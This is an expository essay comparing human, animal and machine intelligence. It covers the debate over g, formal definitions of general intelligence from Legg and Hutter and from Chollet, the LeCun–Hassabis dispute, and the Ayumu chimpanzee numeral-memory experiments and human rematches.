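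Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index calculated from measures such as income and education. High status doesn't cause people to have a high income or a degree. They say g likewise results from the correlations between abilities and can't cause them. In *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g* (2017), they extend this to species, arguing that treating g as a common consequence suits an evolutionary approach better than treating it as a common cause.

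None of this makes g arbitrary. Kovacs and Conway report that when test batteries cover enough broad abilities, their general factors are identical, and they still consider IQ useful for predicting how people will do in life. But the positive manifold doesn't settle whether people have a general ability, since theories with and without one both predict it. Someone who believes in many separate mechanisms can accept all of Carroll's findings.

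### A larger capacity in humans

Correlations among humans can't show why humans differ from other primates, so a theory of that difference needs other evidence. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human thought became distinctive mainly through a general increase in how much information the brain can handle. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. Their theory is not about g, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing about differences within a species. They also accept that specialised abilities rule out a single definition of intelligence for all species.

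They argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which explain human uniqueness by one special adaptation, such as grammar, understanding other minds, or the cheat detection that Cosmides and Tooby proposed. An adaptation for language would do little to explain mathematics or tool use. Nor would it explain why humans do better at tasks that are too simple and artificial for evolution to have prepared anyone for. In one such task, subjects pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys took 3,508 trials on average, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. In a task of telling sequences apart, people reached 90% accuracy in 30 trials and macaques in 400.

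These differences are large, though learning speed depends on more than capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's lead partly to instruction, and they warn that differences in motivation often confound such comparisons. Still, the human advantage extends to many tasks that have little in common, as a general cause would lead us to expect.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in amount could look like a difference in kind. Consider the sequence ABAB. A learner who can hold only three items in mind sees ABA and cannot tell that a pair is repeating. With room for one more item, she can discover the rule and apply it to CDCD. A computer model that searched for rules shorter than the sequences themselves could detect hardly any patterns until it could use more than four or five items. A modest increase in memory could therefore make possible analogies, grammar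 and other kinds of thinking that depend on relating several things at once.

For single tasks, the theory predicts that other primates will have some success even at skills thought to be uniquely human, but that humans will do better at tasks that depend on learning, attention, memory or self-control. The human lead should be largest on tasks that require keeping the most in mind. Experiments on copying fit this prediction well. By watching others, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box when the solution had one or two stages, but only children aged three and four managed a three-stage solution.

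Cantlon and Piantadosi treat some cases in which animals seem to outperform humans as specialisations, such as the remarkable species-specific memory that many songbirds have for sequences. They question whether the chimpanzees that recalled flashed numerals outperformed humans at all. Those chimpanzees had practised for a year, completing about 10,000 trials. Even so, by Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, they generally performed within the human range with five numerals, and with six they were 65% accurate, compared with 80% for people. In a game of finding matching pairs by turning over two cards at a time, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people could keep track of twelve.

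If a chimpanzee did beat equally practised people at recalling numerals, the result would be harder for Cantlon and Piantadosi to explain than for a defender of g. They say that an adaptation for a particular kind of problem is unlikely to explain how fast a species learns about arbitrary objects like wooden blocks. Numerals on a touchscreen are just as arbitrary to a chimpanzee, so they could not easily attribute its win to a specialisation. They could reply that capacity varies with the kind of information, since they accept that two species might have equal capacity for simple visual features but unequal capacity for recognising objects. But a capacity is less general if it varies more from one kind of task to another.

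## The view that general intelligence is breadth of achievement or learning

Many AI researchers hold that a mind is general to the degree that it reaches many goals in many environments, or learns many new tasks efficiently. They leave open whether a general factor, a large information capacity or something else explains this performance. A mind can lose to a specialist at one task and still be general, as a decathlete can lose the 100 metres to a sprinter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "superintelligence" for minds that greatly outperform people across many domains, remarks that animals already exceed humans in narrow ones. A chimpanzee outperforming humans at recalling numerals would be another example.

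The two best-known definitions of this sort differ over whether a mind should get credit for what it can already do.

### Success across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They drew this wording from definitions experts had given of human intelligence, and then turned it into a formula.

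In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a numerical reward. They use rewards because nobody can explain the goal to most machines, just as animal trainers use food because they can't explain the goal to a dog. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins were strongly biased towards heads, an intelligent player would notice after a while and start guessing two.

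The formula adds up an agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means that the sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
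- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

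Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this argument for the weights.

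Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, one of two levers always gives a reward. In the second, simplified from one that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and a real description of chess would take far more than 6 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
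|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.016 | 0.327 |

The chess program's total is 1/64 × 1, or about 0.016. The learner's total is 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/64 × 0.1, or about 0.327. So by this measure the learner is about 21 times as intelligent, even though it plays chess badly, because chess is complex and carries little weight. If the learner's reward from the levers fell from 0.9 to 0.8, its total would drop by 0.025, which is more than a perfect chess player gains from chess.

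This effect is far stronger in the full measure. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen letters of text, has a weight below 10⁻³⁰. A chimpanzee's score would therefore hardly rise from beating humans at recalling numerals, nor would a human's from beating chimpanzees at chess or cookery. People could score clearly higher only by doing better in a great many environments, or in very simple ones. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would do. They point out that much of the human brain is set up to process sensory input, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with us.

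The measure ranks simple machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ranks below a very basic program that records which actions have brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats them. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

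The formula defines intelligence, but it does not provide a test for people or animals. No program can work out the complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a chimpanzee or a student. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but cannot establish how close it is. Legg and Hutter had already defended such a definition by comparing intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define precisely even though no set of tests can prove that a given sequence is random.

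The formula also does not measure how an agent achieves its results. Legg and Hutter would accept an agent that looked up every answer in a huge table, if it succeeded in enough environments. A large enough collection of specialised mechanisms could score as high as a single general-purpose one.

### Learning a lot from a little

A gigantic table of answers would do badly on the main alternative definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the task into a program or by training the program on unlimited data. Neither makes the program better at handling something new. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the company let the public play against it, non-champions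 found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its engineers.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving aside some averaging, each task contributes:

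value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

- Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet says openly that this is subjective.
- Skill is the level that the learner reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a learner would still have to work out after finding the simplest method that did perfectly in training. It is 0 if that method also works in the test.
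- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the learner had at the start.
- Experience is the new and relevant information that the learner received during training.

Chollet measures experience by how much new information the learner receives, rather than by the number of trials. If a fast learner masters a task in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, he counts only the first 10 for the fast learner, even if its training continues. He counts all 100 for the slow one, because the information it failed to absorb was still new to it each time.

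He therefore thinks a comparison is fair only if the two learners can learn the same tasks and have similar prior knowledge. The tester should then compare how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill. The contest between Ayumu and the students met hardly any of these conditions, and only Ayumu had practised.

Suppose a trained chimpanzee gets 80% right and an untrained student gets 70%. To apply Chollet's formula, we compare what each needed to reach 70%. In the invented figures below, the value of the task is 1, and the whole solution contains 1 unit of information. A slow learner's experience can exceed 1 unit because the learner receives the same information repeatedly.

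| | Untrained student | Trained chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.0875 | 0.0175 |

The student's contribution is 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, and the chimpanzee's is 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 4. The student is therefore five times as efficient, despite a lower raw score. If we counted only experience, the student would be almost 20 times as efficient. Including prior knowledge narrows the gap because the student already knew the numerals and their order, which the chimpanzee had to learn from nothing. The student had been counting since the age of three, so "untrained" is a misleading description.

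The contest matters even less because the formula gives little weight to tasks with low generalisation difficulty. Each trial shows the numerals in new positions, but the method that worked in training still works, so the generalisation difficulty is probably close to zero. The task would therefore add very little to anyone's score.

Even if Ayumu beat people who had practised as much as he had, Chollet would not call him more intelligent for it. Chollet calls the highest skill a learner can reach on a task the learner's potential, and says that comparing two systems' best results does not compare their intelligence. A person who could never match Ayumu, however long she practised, would lack some cognitive ability that he had, but that ability would be specific to the task unless he also learned other tasks better.

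Intelligence may also involve more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's proposal written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. An elderly doctor, for example, may no longer learn quickly but can still diagnose almost any illness. Under Chollet's definition, her knowledge counts for little, and even counts against her when she takes up a related subject, while under Legg and Hutter's, whatever she can achieve with it counts in her favor.

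### The same standard for animals and machines

Shevlin and colleagues require breadth, but they also require that a mind use the same core resources across different tasks. They say that we judge people more intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because people can apply their abilities to far more tasks, not because they calculate better or faster.

They judge animals in the same way. Their examples are communication and social learning in bees, long-distance navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in the crow family. In each case, they say, "intelligence" refers to versatility as well as the complexity of the task. Navigation is weaker evidence of versatility than social learning or tool use, because it could be as specialised as a pigeon's homing. But no single skill can show breadth, so a researcher would have to test the same animals on several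 unrelated tasks.

Shevlin and colleagues describe the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that applied such tests to machines. Artificial agents had to obtain rewards in a simulated world with realistic physics, using abilities that researchers test in animals, such as getting round obstacles and tracking objects that had gone out of sight. The agents could explore a "playground" beforehand but could not practise the test tasks. Chollet asks for much the same safeguard, which the numeral experiments lacked.

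Some artificial systems have no body and so cannot take tests like these. For them, Shevlin and colleagues suggest more abstract comparisons, such as how well a system transfers what it learns to another task, how long it retains information and whether it corrects its errors. They also propose grouping minds by how they learn. Many animals learn by association, while fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, learn by watching their own kind. Perhaps only humans and birds can work out how to complete a task by reasoning about causes. The result would be a profile of each kind of mind, which need not be reduced to a single score.

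In 2019, Shevlin and colleagues concluded that even the best artificial systems had far less general intelligence than many animals. They had in mind systems like AlphaGo, which could not use its knowledge of Go for anything else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who treat generality as a matter of degree, cite AlphaGo's later development into MuZero as an example of AI becoming both more capable and more general.

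### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 the argument over breadth became a public quarrel. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder reports that he objected to people using the term for human-level intelligence, because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, where good play depends on exploring a huge tree of possible moves and people have too little memory to do it well.

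Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, because brains approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation). He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

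The argument from theory is the weaker of the two. A home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any computation if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would say it had general intelligence. Hassabis speaks of learning, but this makes little difference because, as Legg and Hutter observe, a system that tries a vast number of possible solutions may eventually find one without much intelligence. Chimpanzee brains might also approximate Turing machines, in which case the argument would not distinguish humans from chimpanzees.

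The argument from inventions is better because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory in fields that evolution did not prepare them for, such as aircraft design. Chollet makes the same point about the human body, which he says evolved for running on the savannah but can climb Everest and swim across lakes.

In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had made the same objection. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They interpret Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They say humans have neither ability because their time, memory and attention are finite.

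They are right that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems, and Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems must specialise. But one tiny share can be much broader than another. A library with a million books and a shelf with twenty both hold a negligible fraction of the books that someone could write, yet the library is far more general. So the reply refutes the claim that people can in practice learn anything, but not the claim that they can learn much more than other animals.

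Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise the two definitions. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because nothing with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter propose a scale, which can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. The objection would be a good one if they had made perfect performance the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues also say the definition stresses ability over adaptability, which is only partly fair, since an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework often has to discover what earns rewards as it goes along.

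Chollet can consistently call human intelligence general "in a limited sense", though they object that this is a contradiction. He uses "general" to mean covering a broad range of tasks, and a broad range can still have limits. He also says that every measure of intelligence has to specify its range. He agrees with much of their evidence. For example, he reports that people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow when the task is to find the longest route.

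LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and could also do useful things that we can't. They would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. Chollet wants to measure similar quantities, so he and LeCun's group disagree less about what to test than about whether to call it general. By either standard, Ayumu's score would matter less than how long he took to reach it and what else he could learn.

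## Whether chimpanzees have better working memory than humans

Ayumu reached his famous score only after long training. He was one of six chimpanzees in the numeral experiments at Kyoto University, which tested three mother–offspring pairs: Ai and Ayumu, Chloe and Cleo, and Pan and Pal. Ai had learned long before to label sets of objects with numerals. The other five were used to laboratory tests but first worked with numerals in 2004, when the three young chimpanzees were about four years old.

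### From learning numerals to recalling them

The chimpanzees first learned the order of the numerals. Training began with 1 and 2, which appeared in random positions on a touch screen, and a chimpanzee that touched them in ascending order earned a small piece of apple or half a raisin. Once it could do this reliably, the researchers added 3, then 4, and so on up to 9. Each beginner needed at least 551 sessions to learn the whole sequence. A typical session had about 50 trials, which makes more than 27,000 in total, so the roughly 10,000 trials that Cantlon and Piantadosi mention can cover only part of the training.

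The next task, the masking task, tested memory. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares replaced the others, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. It could look at the screen for as long as it liked before the first touch. Guessing rarely works, because there are 120 possible orders for five numerals and only one is right. The young chimpanzees did better than their mothers. Ayumu reached nine masked numerals, Cleo seven and Pal six, while the mothers Chloe and Pan reached four.

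In the limited-hold task, subjects could no longer look at the numerals for as long as they wanted. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. Inoue and Matsuzawa chose 650 milliseconds to match the average time before the first touch in the five-numeral masking task, and 210 milliseconds because it is close to the time one human eye movement takes. At 210 milliseconds, subjects don't have time to look around the screen, so they have to take in all five numerals at a glance.

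Only Ai, Ayumu and nine university students took this test. A trial counted as correct if the subject touched all five squares in the right order. The table combines the pattern that Inoue and Matsuzawa reported with percentages for the longest and shortest exposures from *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009).

| Exposure | Ayumu | Nine students, on average | Ai |
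|---|---|---|---|
| 650 milliseconds | about 79% | about 79% | below the students |
| 430 milliseconds | almost unchanged | lower than at 650 | below the students |
| 210 milliseconds | about 79% | about 38% | below the students |

Over 50 trials at the shortest exposure, these rates would give Ayumu about 40 complete sequences and a student about 19. Somebody who guessed would probably get none. Ayumu's lead was statistically significant at 430 and 210 milliseconds, but he had no lead at 650. The result therefore shows only that one chimpanzee outperformed the students at short exposures.

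### What happened when humans practised

Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of the limited-hold task, compared with one for each student. Ayumu had a bigger advantage from his long practice on the masking task, where he had learned to memorise every numeral before touching the first. The students had never done anything like it.

Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice at the task and found that they became as accurate as Ayumu. This refutes the claim that adult humans cannot do what he did, but a sample of two cannot show how many of us could. Later writers disagree about how much practice the two needed. In a letter to *Science* that Collins quotes, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson said that people could match Ayumu after "even very moderate practice". Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, describe the same training as extensive.

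Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, also trained two students, using 300 blocks of 50 trials at 650 milliseconds. By the end, the students got 100% and 98% of trials right. They conclude that with adequate practice both students substantially outperformed the chimpanzee. This is hardly surprising at 650 milliseconds, since students with no practice had already matched a highly trained Ayumu.

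Ayumu, however, had not practised at 210 milliseconds before the test, as Cook and Wilson acknowledge, and Inoue and Matsuzawa report that shorter exposures made almost no difference to him from the first session. The students got steadily worse as the exposures got shorter. So he did not need practice at that speed, and the two people in the rematch may have needed it. But he may already have learned the skill from the masking task. If he could take in five numerals in a fifth of a second, the extra time at 650 milliseconds would not have helped him, which would explain why his score stayed level. He still failed about one trial in five at every exposure length, which suggests that those errors had another cause, such as lapses of attention.

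Practice does not fully explain the scores either. Ai had more experience with numerals than any other chimpanzee in the group and did the same ten sessions as her son Ayumu, yet she scored below students who had never seen the task. Cook and Wilson point out that none of the other five chimpanzees matched Ayumu. In his review, *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees*, Matsuzawa writes that all three young chimpanzees outperformed human adults. Both statements could be true if the other two, Cleo and Pal, beat untrained adults but fell short of Ayumu.

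Inoue and Matsuzawa chose Ayumu for the comparison because he was the best of the three young chimpanzees, whereas the human figure is an average. The best of three individuals drawn at random from a bell curve is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This selection favored Ayumu over the average student, but it does not explain how he also beat the best of the nine students.

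People with good memories do not necessarily do well at this task. Neuroanthropology's *Chimps with Photographic Memories* (2008) describes a contest between Ayumu and Ben Pridmore, a memory champion. With the numerals on screen for a fifth of a second, Ayumu scored 90% and Pridmore 33%, about the same as an ordinary student. One televised contest is weak evidence, but memory champions typically rely on techniques that take longer than a fifth of a second, such as placing items along an imagined route. If Pridmore's training did not help him with flashed numerals, Ayumu's skill may likewise be of little use on other tasks.

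### Eight and nine numerals

Matsuzawa was not persuaded by the rematches. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that he asked the science writer Virginia Morell why researchers would practise to equal a chimpanzee, and told her that he did not understand "this need for us to always be superior in all domains". He said that recalling numerals was the one thing chimpanzees did better, and that they could do it immediately. This misses the critics' point, because they gave people practice to match the practice Ayumu had had. "Immediately" is true only of Ayumu's first attempts at the shorter exposures.

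Matsuzawa's better reply was also to make the task harder. According to New Scientist's *Still dumber than a chimpanzee* (2009), he told a scientific meeting that he had kept training both chimpanzees and humans, with more numerals and shorter exposures. He said that people who practised could manage six numerals at most. With seven or eight they failed nearly every time, while Ayumu's accuracy never fell below 40%. If this is right, practice closes the gap at five numerals but leaves a large one at eight.

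The claim is hard to assess because the report of the meeting omits how many people practised and for how long. The accounts of Ayumu's scores also don't agree very well. Roberts and Quillinan cite 80% for eight numerals at 210 milliseconds, which is consistent with "never below 40%" but much more impressive. In an interview with EarthSky (2009), Matsuzawa said that young chimpanzees had no problem at all with eight numerals, while undergraduates already found five very difficult. The undergraduates' accuracy with five was about 40%, which is what the untrained students scored in 2007, so the comparison doesn't show how people who have practised would perform.

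By 2013 Matsuzawa was making a stronger claim. Main's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans* reports that he showed a video of Ayumu recalling nine numerals and said that six out of six chimpanzees could do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Chloe and Pan, who had stopped at four numerals in a version of the task with no time limit. They may have improved a great deal since then, but the other reports all single out the young chimpanzees, or Ayumu alone.

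Roberts and Quillinan looked for humans who could match Ayumu by putting a version of the task online as a game. Over a month, about 170 people completed some 16,500 trials. Among players who got more than three-quarters of their five-numeral trials right, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds or less. Because Roberts and Quillinan selected these players for their high scores, the result shows only that such people are not very rare.

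With more numerals, the players fell behind. One of them got four out of five trials right with six numerals and three out of five with seven, but that is too few trials to prove much. With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, the best player succeeded in 18% of 174 trials, and all the players together succeeded in 75 of 2,347, or about 3%. That is far better than guessing, which would succeed once in 362,880 attempts, but far below the scores that Matsuzawa reports for Ayumu. The game was also easier than the original task, because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. A player who remembered where 1, 2, 3 and 5 were knew that the remaining square was 4, whereas someone who misses a numeral in the original task may not know where it belongs in the order.

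Roberts and Quillinan conclude that humans are better at this task than the 2007 experiment suggested, and that chimpanzees are better still. This seems fair for people with little practice. But the median player completed only 24 trials, and practice clearly helped. In their analysis, each extra thousand trials was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals players got right, though this may be partly because people who were good at the game kept playing. No published test appears to have had people practise eight or nine numerals for nearly as long as Ayumu did, though Matsuzawa may be right that people with that much practice would still lose to him.

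### Did humans trade memory for language?

Matsuzawa attributes the chimpanzees' advantage to a trade-off. In the wild, a chimpanzee benefits from seeing at a glance which trees have the most fruit while keeping an eye on its superiors. According to New Scientist, he suggests that our ancestors shared this ability and lost it as their brains took on other tasks, such as language. If Gopnik is right that a mind can gain one ability only at the expense of another, we should expect losses of this kind.

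The comparison with eidetic imagery partly fits the idea. Roberts and Quillinan cite estimates that 2% to 15% of children aged six to ten can accurately describe a detailed picture after it is taken away, using the present tense as if they could still see it. The ability declines by adulthood. Young chimpanzees likewise did better than older ones at the masking task. If children lose a photographic sort of memory as they master language, a species might have done the same as it evolved.

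Yet chimpanzees also seem to get worse with age, even though they do not learn to speak. Age is a simpler explanation than language for why Ai did worse than Ayumu. Ai had some language training and Ayumu had none, but Chloe and Pan, who had never learned to use numerals as labels, also did badly. Adult students were therefore the wrong humans to compare with a young chimpanzee. Children of about Ayumu's age, given the same training, would have been a better test of whether the species differ.

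Evidence from individual people is mixed. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws huge and accurate cityscapes from memory, was late to develop language, as the trade-off would predict. But a woman whom researchers called Elizabeth had both a strong eidetic memory and a good memory for the sounds of words.

Roberts and Quillinan could also test Matsuzawa's more specific version of the hypothesis, which is that people cannot help connecting a numeral with its name and meaning, and these extra associations take up space in working memory. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean little to them. Some versions of the online game replaced the numerals with colours, arrows, letters or arbitrary shapes. Players got about 10% fewer symbols right in these versions, and no player did significantly better. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because everybody has had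 years of practice with numerals, and players may have started giving the new symbols meanings as they learned their order.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu might have synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of perception sets off another. Some people with synaesthesia see each numeral in its own colour, which can make a display easier to remember. According to Science News Explores' *Chimp's gift for numbers*, the idea came to Humphrey at a conference in 2011, where he heard one talk about Ayumu and another about synaesthesia. Matsuzawa disagreed and maintained that chimpanzees simply recall things faster than people. Nobody had found synaesthesia in an animal, so the suggestion was a guess. It would, however, explain why Ayumu did so much better than chimpanzees with a similar upbringing and training, which the trade-off does not.

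The chimpanzees' advantage may also be partly visual. Chimpanzees move their eyes more often than people do and rest them more briefly on each point, which Roberts and Quillinan say makes them more effective at scanning a scene. That would help most at the middle exposure, since 210 milliseconds leaves hardly any time to scan. In the online game, though, when nine numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, players touched the first one correctly about 80% of the time and then usually went wrong, which suggests that they could see the numerals but lost track of where they had been.

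### Numerals up to 19

*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes how the same six chimpanzees later learned two-digit numerals. They were trained between 2011 and 2014, when the young ones were 10 to 14 years old. At best, Ayumu touched all the numerals from 1 to 17 in order. Masking the numerals made the task harder for the chimpanzees in general, but in some conditions it made little difference to Ayumu. Across 24 versions of the task, his average accuracy was 85%, compared with 79% for Pal, 75% for Ai and Cleo, 61% for Chloe and 57% for Pan.

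Six humans also took part in this study, but only in the version without masking, where the numerals stayed on the screen, so the study provides no new comparison of memory between the species. They had to touch four numerals between 1 and 19 in ascending order, and they got between 94% and 100% right. Four of the chimpanzees did the same test and made no mistakes when all four numerals had one digit, but they had more trouble with two-digit numerals. The humans also made occasional mistakes when one-digit and two-digit numerals appeared together, for example by touching 12 before 6.

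*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that Ayumu and Cleo responded in about 700 milliseconds whatever the numerals were, while people took about 1,000 milliseconds with one-digit numerals and 1,500 with two-digit ones. The human averages leave out one very slow person. But the chimpanzees had years of training, while the humans had none and were not told to hurry. The 2007 memory comparison also had the flaw of unequal training, and nobody seems to have repeated the speed comparison after letting the humans practise.

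### Other ways of testing working memory

Psychologists usually take working memory to include updating information as well as holding it in mind. A shopper adding up prices, for example, has to remember a running total and change it with each new item. The numeral task requires no such updating, because the whole display appears at once and the subject only has to remember it long enough to touch the squares.

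A 2019 foraging experiment came closer to testing working memory in the usual sense. Thirteen zoo chimpanzees searched for food among a set of containers, waiting 15 seconds between choices, and had to remember which ones they had already visited. In The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, reports that the best performers remembered at least four items and that one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. In the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, he compares the chimpanzees' performance to that of seven-year-old children and notes that the task needed no extensive training. The chimpanzees did respectably, but these results do not show that they have better working memory than adult humans.

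Humans had one clear advantage in such searches, which was that they could use a strategy. A person who checks the containers from left to right only has to remember which one comes next. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* reports that chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use search strategies. When people remember more than chimpanzees, the reason may therefore be better strategies as well as greater memory capacity.

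This makes the lowest estimate of chimpanzee memory harder to interpret. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a wide range of experiments and concludes that chimpanzees can hold 2 ± 1 items in working memory, similar to children aged four or five, compared with 7 ± 2 for human adults. The adult figure comes from George Miller's 1956 estimate, which, as Read and colleagues explain, depends on people using strategies to remember more. Nelson Cowan later estimated that people can keep only about four items at the centre of attention at once, which would reduce the human lead from about five items to two.

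An animal that can hold at most three items should not be able to recall five numerals, let alone eight. Collins reports that Read and colleagues question whether the numeral task tests working memory at all. If it doesn't, there is no contradiction, and that would fit the first section's suggestion that Ayumu relied on something more like an image. But at least the best performers in the foraging task also exceeded the 2 ± 1 range, and that task does look like a test of working memory. Perhaps the range is too low for some chimpanzees, or perhaps remembering places is easier for them than the other tasks in the review.

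Language may help people remember places, the opposite of what the trade-off would lead us to expect. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues used a computer version of the matching-pairs game to test whether language links what a person saw with where it was. A player who turns over a picture of a boat can say "boat, top left" to herself and keep repeating it. In the version of the game that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, people could do this and the apes could not, which may partly explain why people did so much better. Words would help much less with five numerals that vanish after a fifth of a second.

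The numeral task does not test memory for the order of events. The subject must touch the numerals in order, but they all appear together, and the subject learned their order beforehand. Even that learning was inflexible at first. After the chimpanzees had mastered the sequence from 1 to 9, they did significantly worse with sequences that began later, such as 7, 8, 9. They seem to have relied on the numeral 1 as a signal to start, and needed further training before they could start from any numeral. When stimuli appear one after another, humans have so far seemed much better than other primates at remembering their order. However, the macaques that were so slow to tell sequences apart are monkeys, and a chimpanzee might do better.

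### One exceptional chimpanzee?

The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans does not hold at five numerals. With practice, people equalled the chimpanzee Ayumu at the exposure time where he had his biggest lead, and beat him where he had no lead. At eight or nine numerals he may well be better than any human who has tried, but the people he has beaten had much less practice than he did, or an unknown amount. His memory is still remarkable, because few would have expected a chimpanzee to equal university students at recalling numerals, and nobody disputes that he did so when the numerals were shown for 650 milliseconds.

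Ayumu may be an exceptional chimpanzee. Milius's *Chimp Champ* reported this suggestion when the result first appeared, and later work has made it more plausible. The other five chimpanzees had broadly similar training and did not catch up with him. Matsuzawa told Main that a few people can also do what Ayumu does, typically people with savant syndrome, who combine one extraordinary skill with a severe mental disability. We should compare Ayumu with these people rather than with typical humans. If we compare typical individuals and leave him out, the chimpanzees' advantage depends mainly on Cleo and Pal, who also had far more training than the students.

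If Ayumu's ability evolved because chimpanzees need it to find fruit and watch their rivals, it should be common among chimpanzees, at least while they are young. If he is the only one who has it to this degree, there may be no lost human ability for the trade-off with language to explain, and his victories are no better evidence about the gap in g between the species than a savant's feats would be. Testing a few dozen young chimpanzees would show whether he is typical, but nobody is likely to do it soon because each would need hundreds of sessions just to learn the numerals.

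## Whether monkeys and apes are more flexible or more rational than humans

The case for better memory in chimpanzees depends mostly on one chimpanzee, Ayumu. But in one test of flexibility, every monkey took a shortcut that most people ignored, so a single gifted animal cannot explain the result. The test measures cognitive set, the tendency to keep using a learned method when a shorter one is available. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins found that people who had learned to solve mazes by a zigzag path mostly kept to it when he gave them mazes that also had a direct route. In a study of chess players, a familiar solution kept even experts from finding a better one, and they performed like players three standard deviations below them in skill.

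### A shortcut that most people ignored

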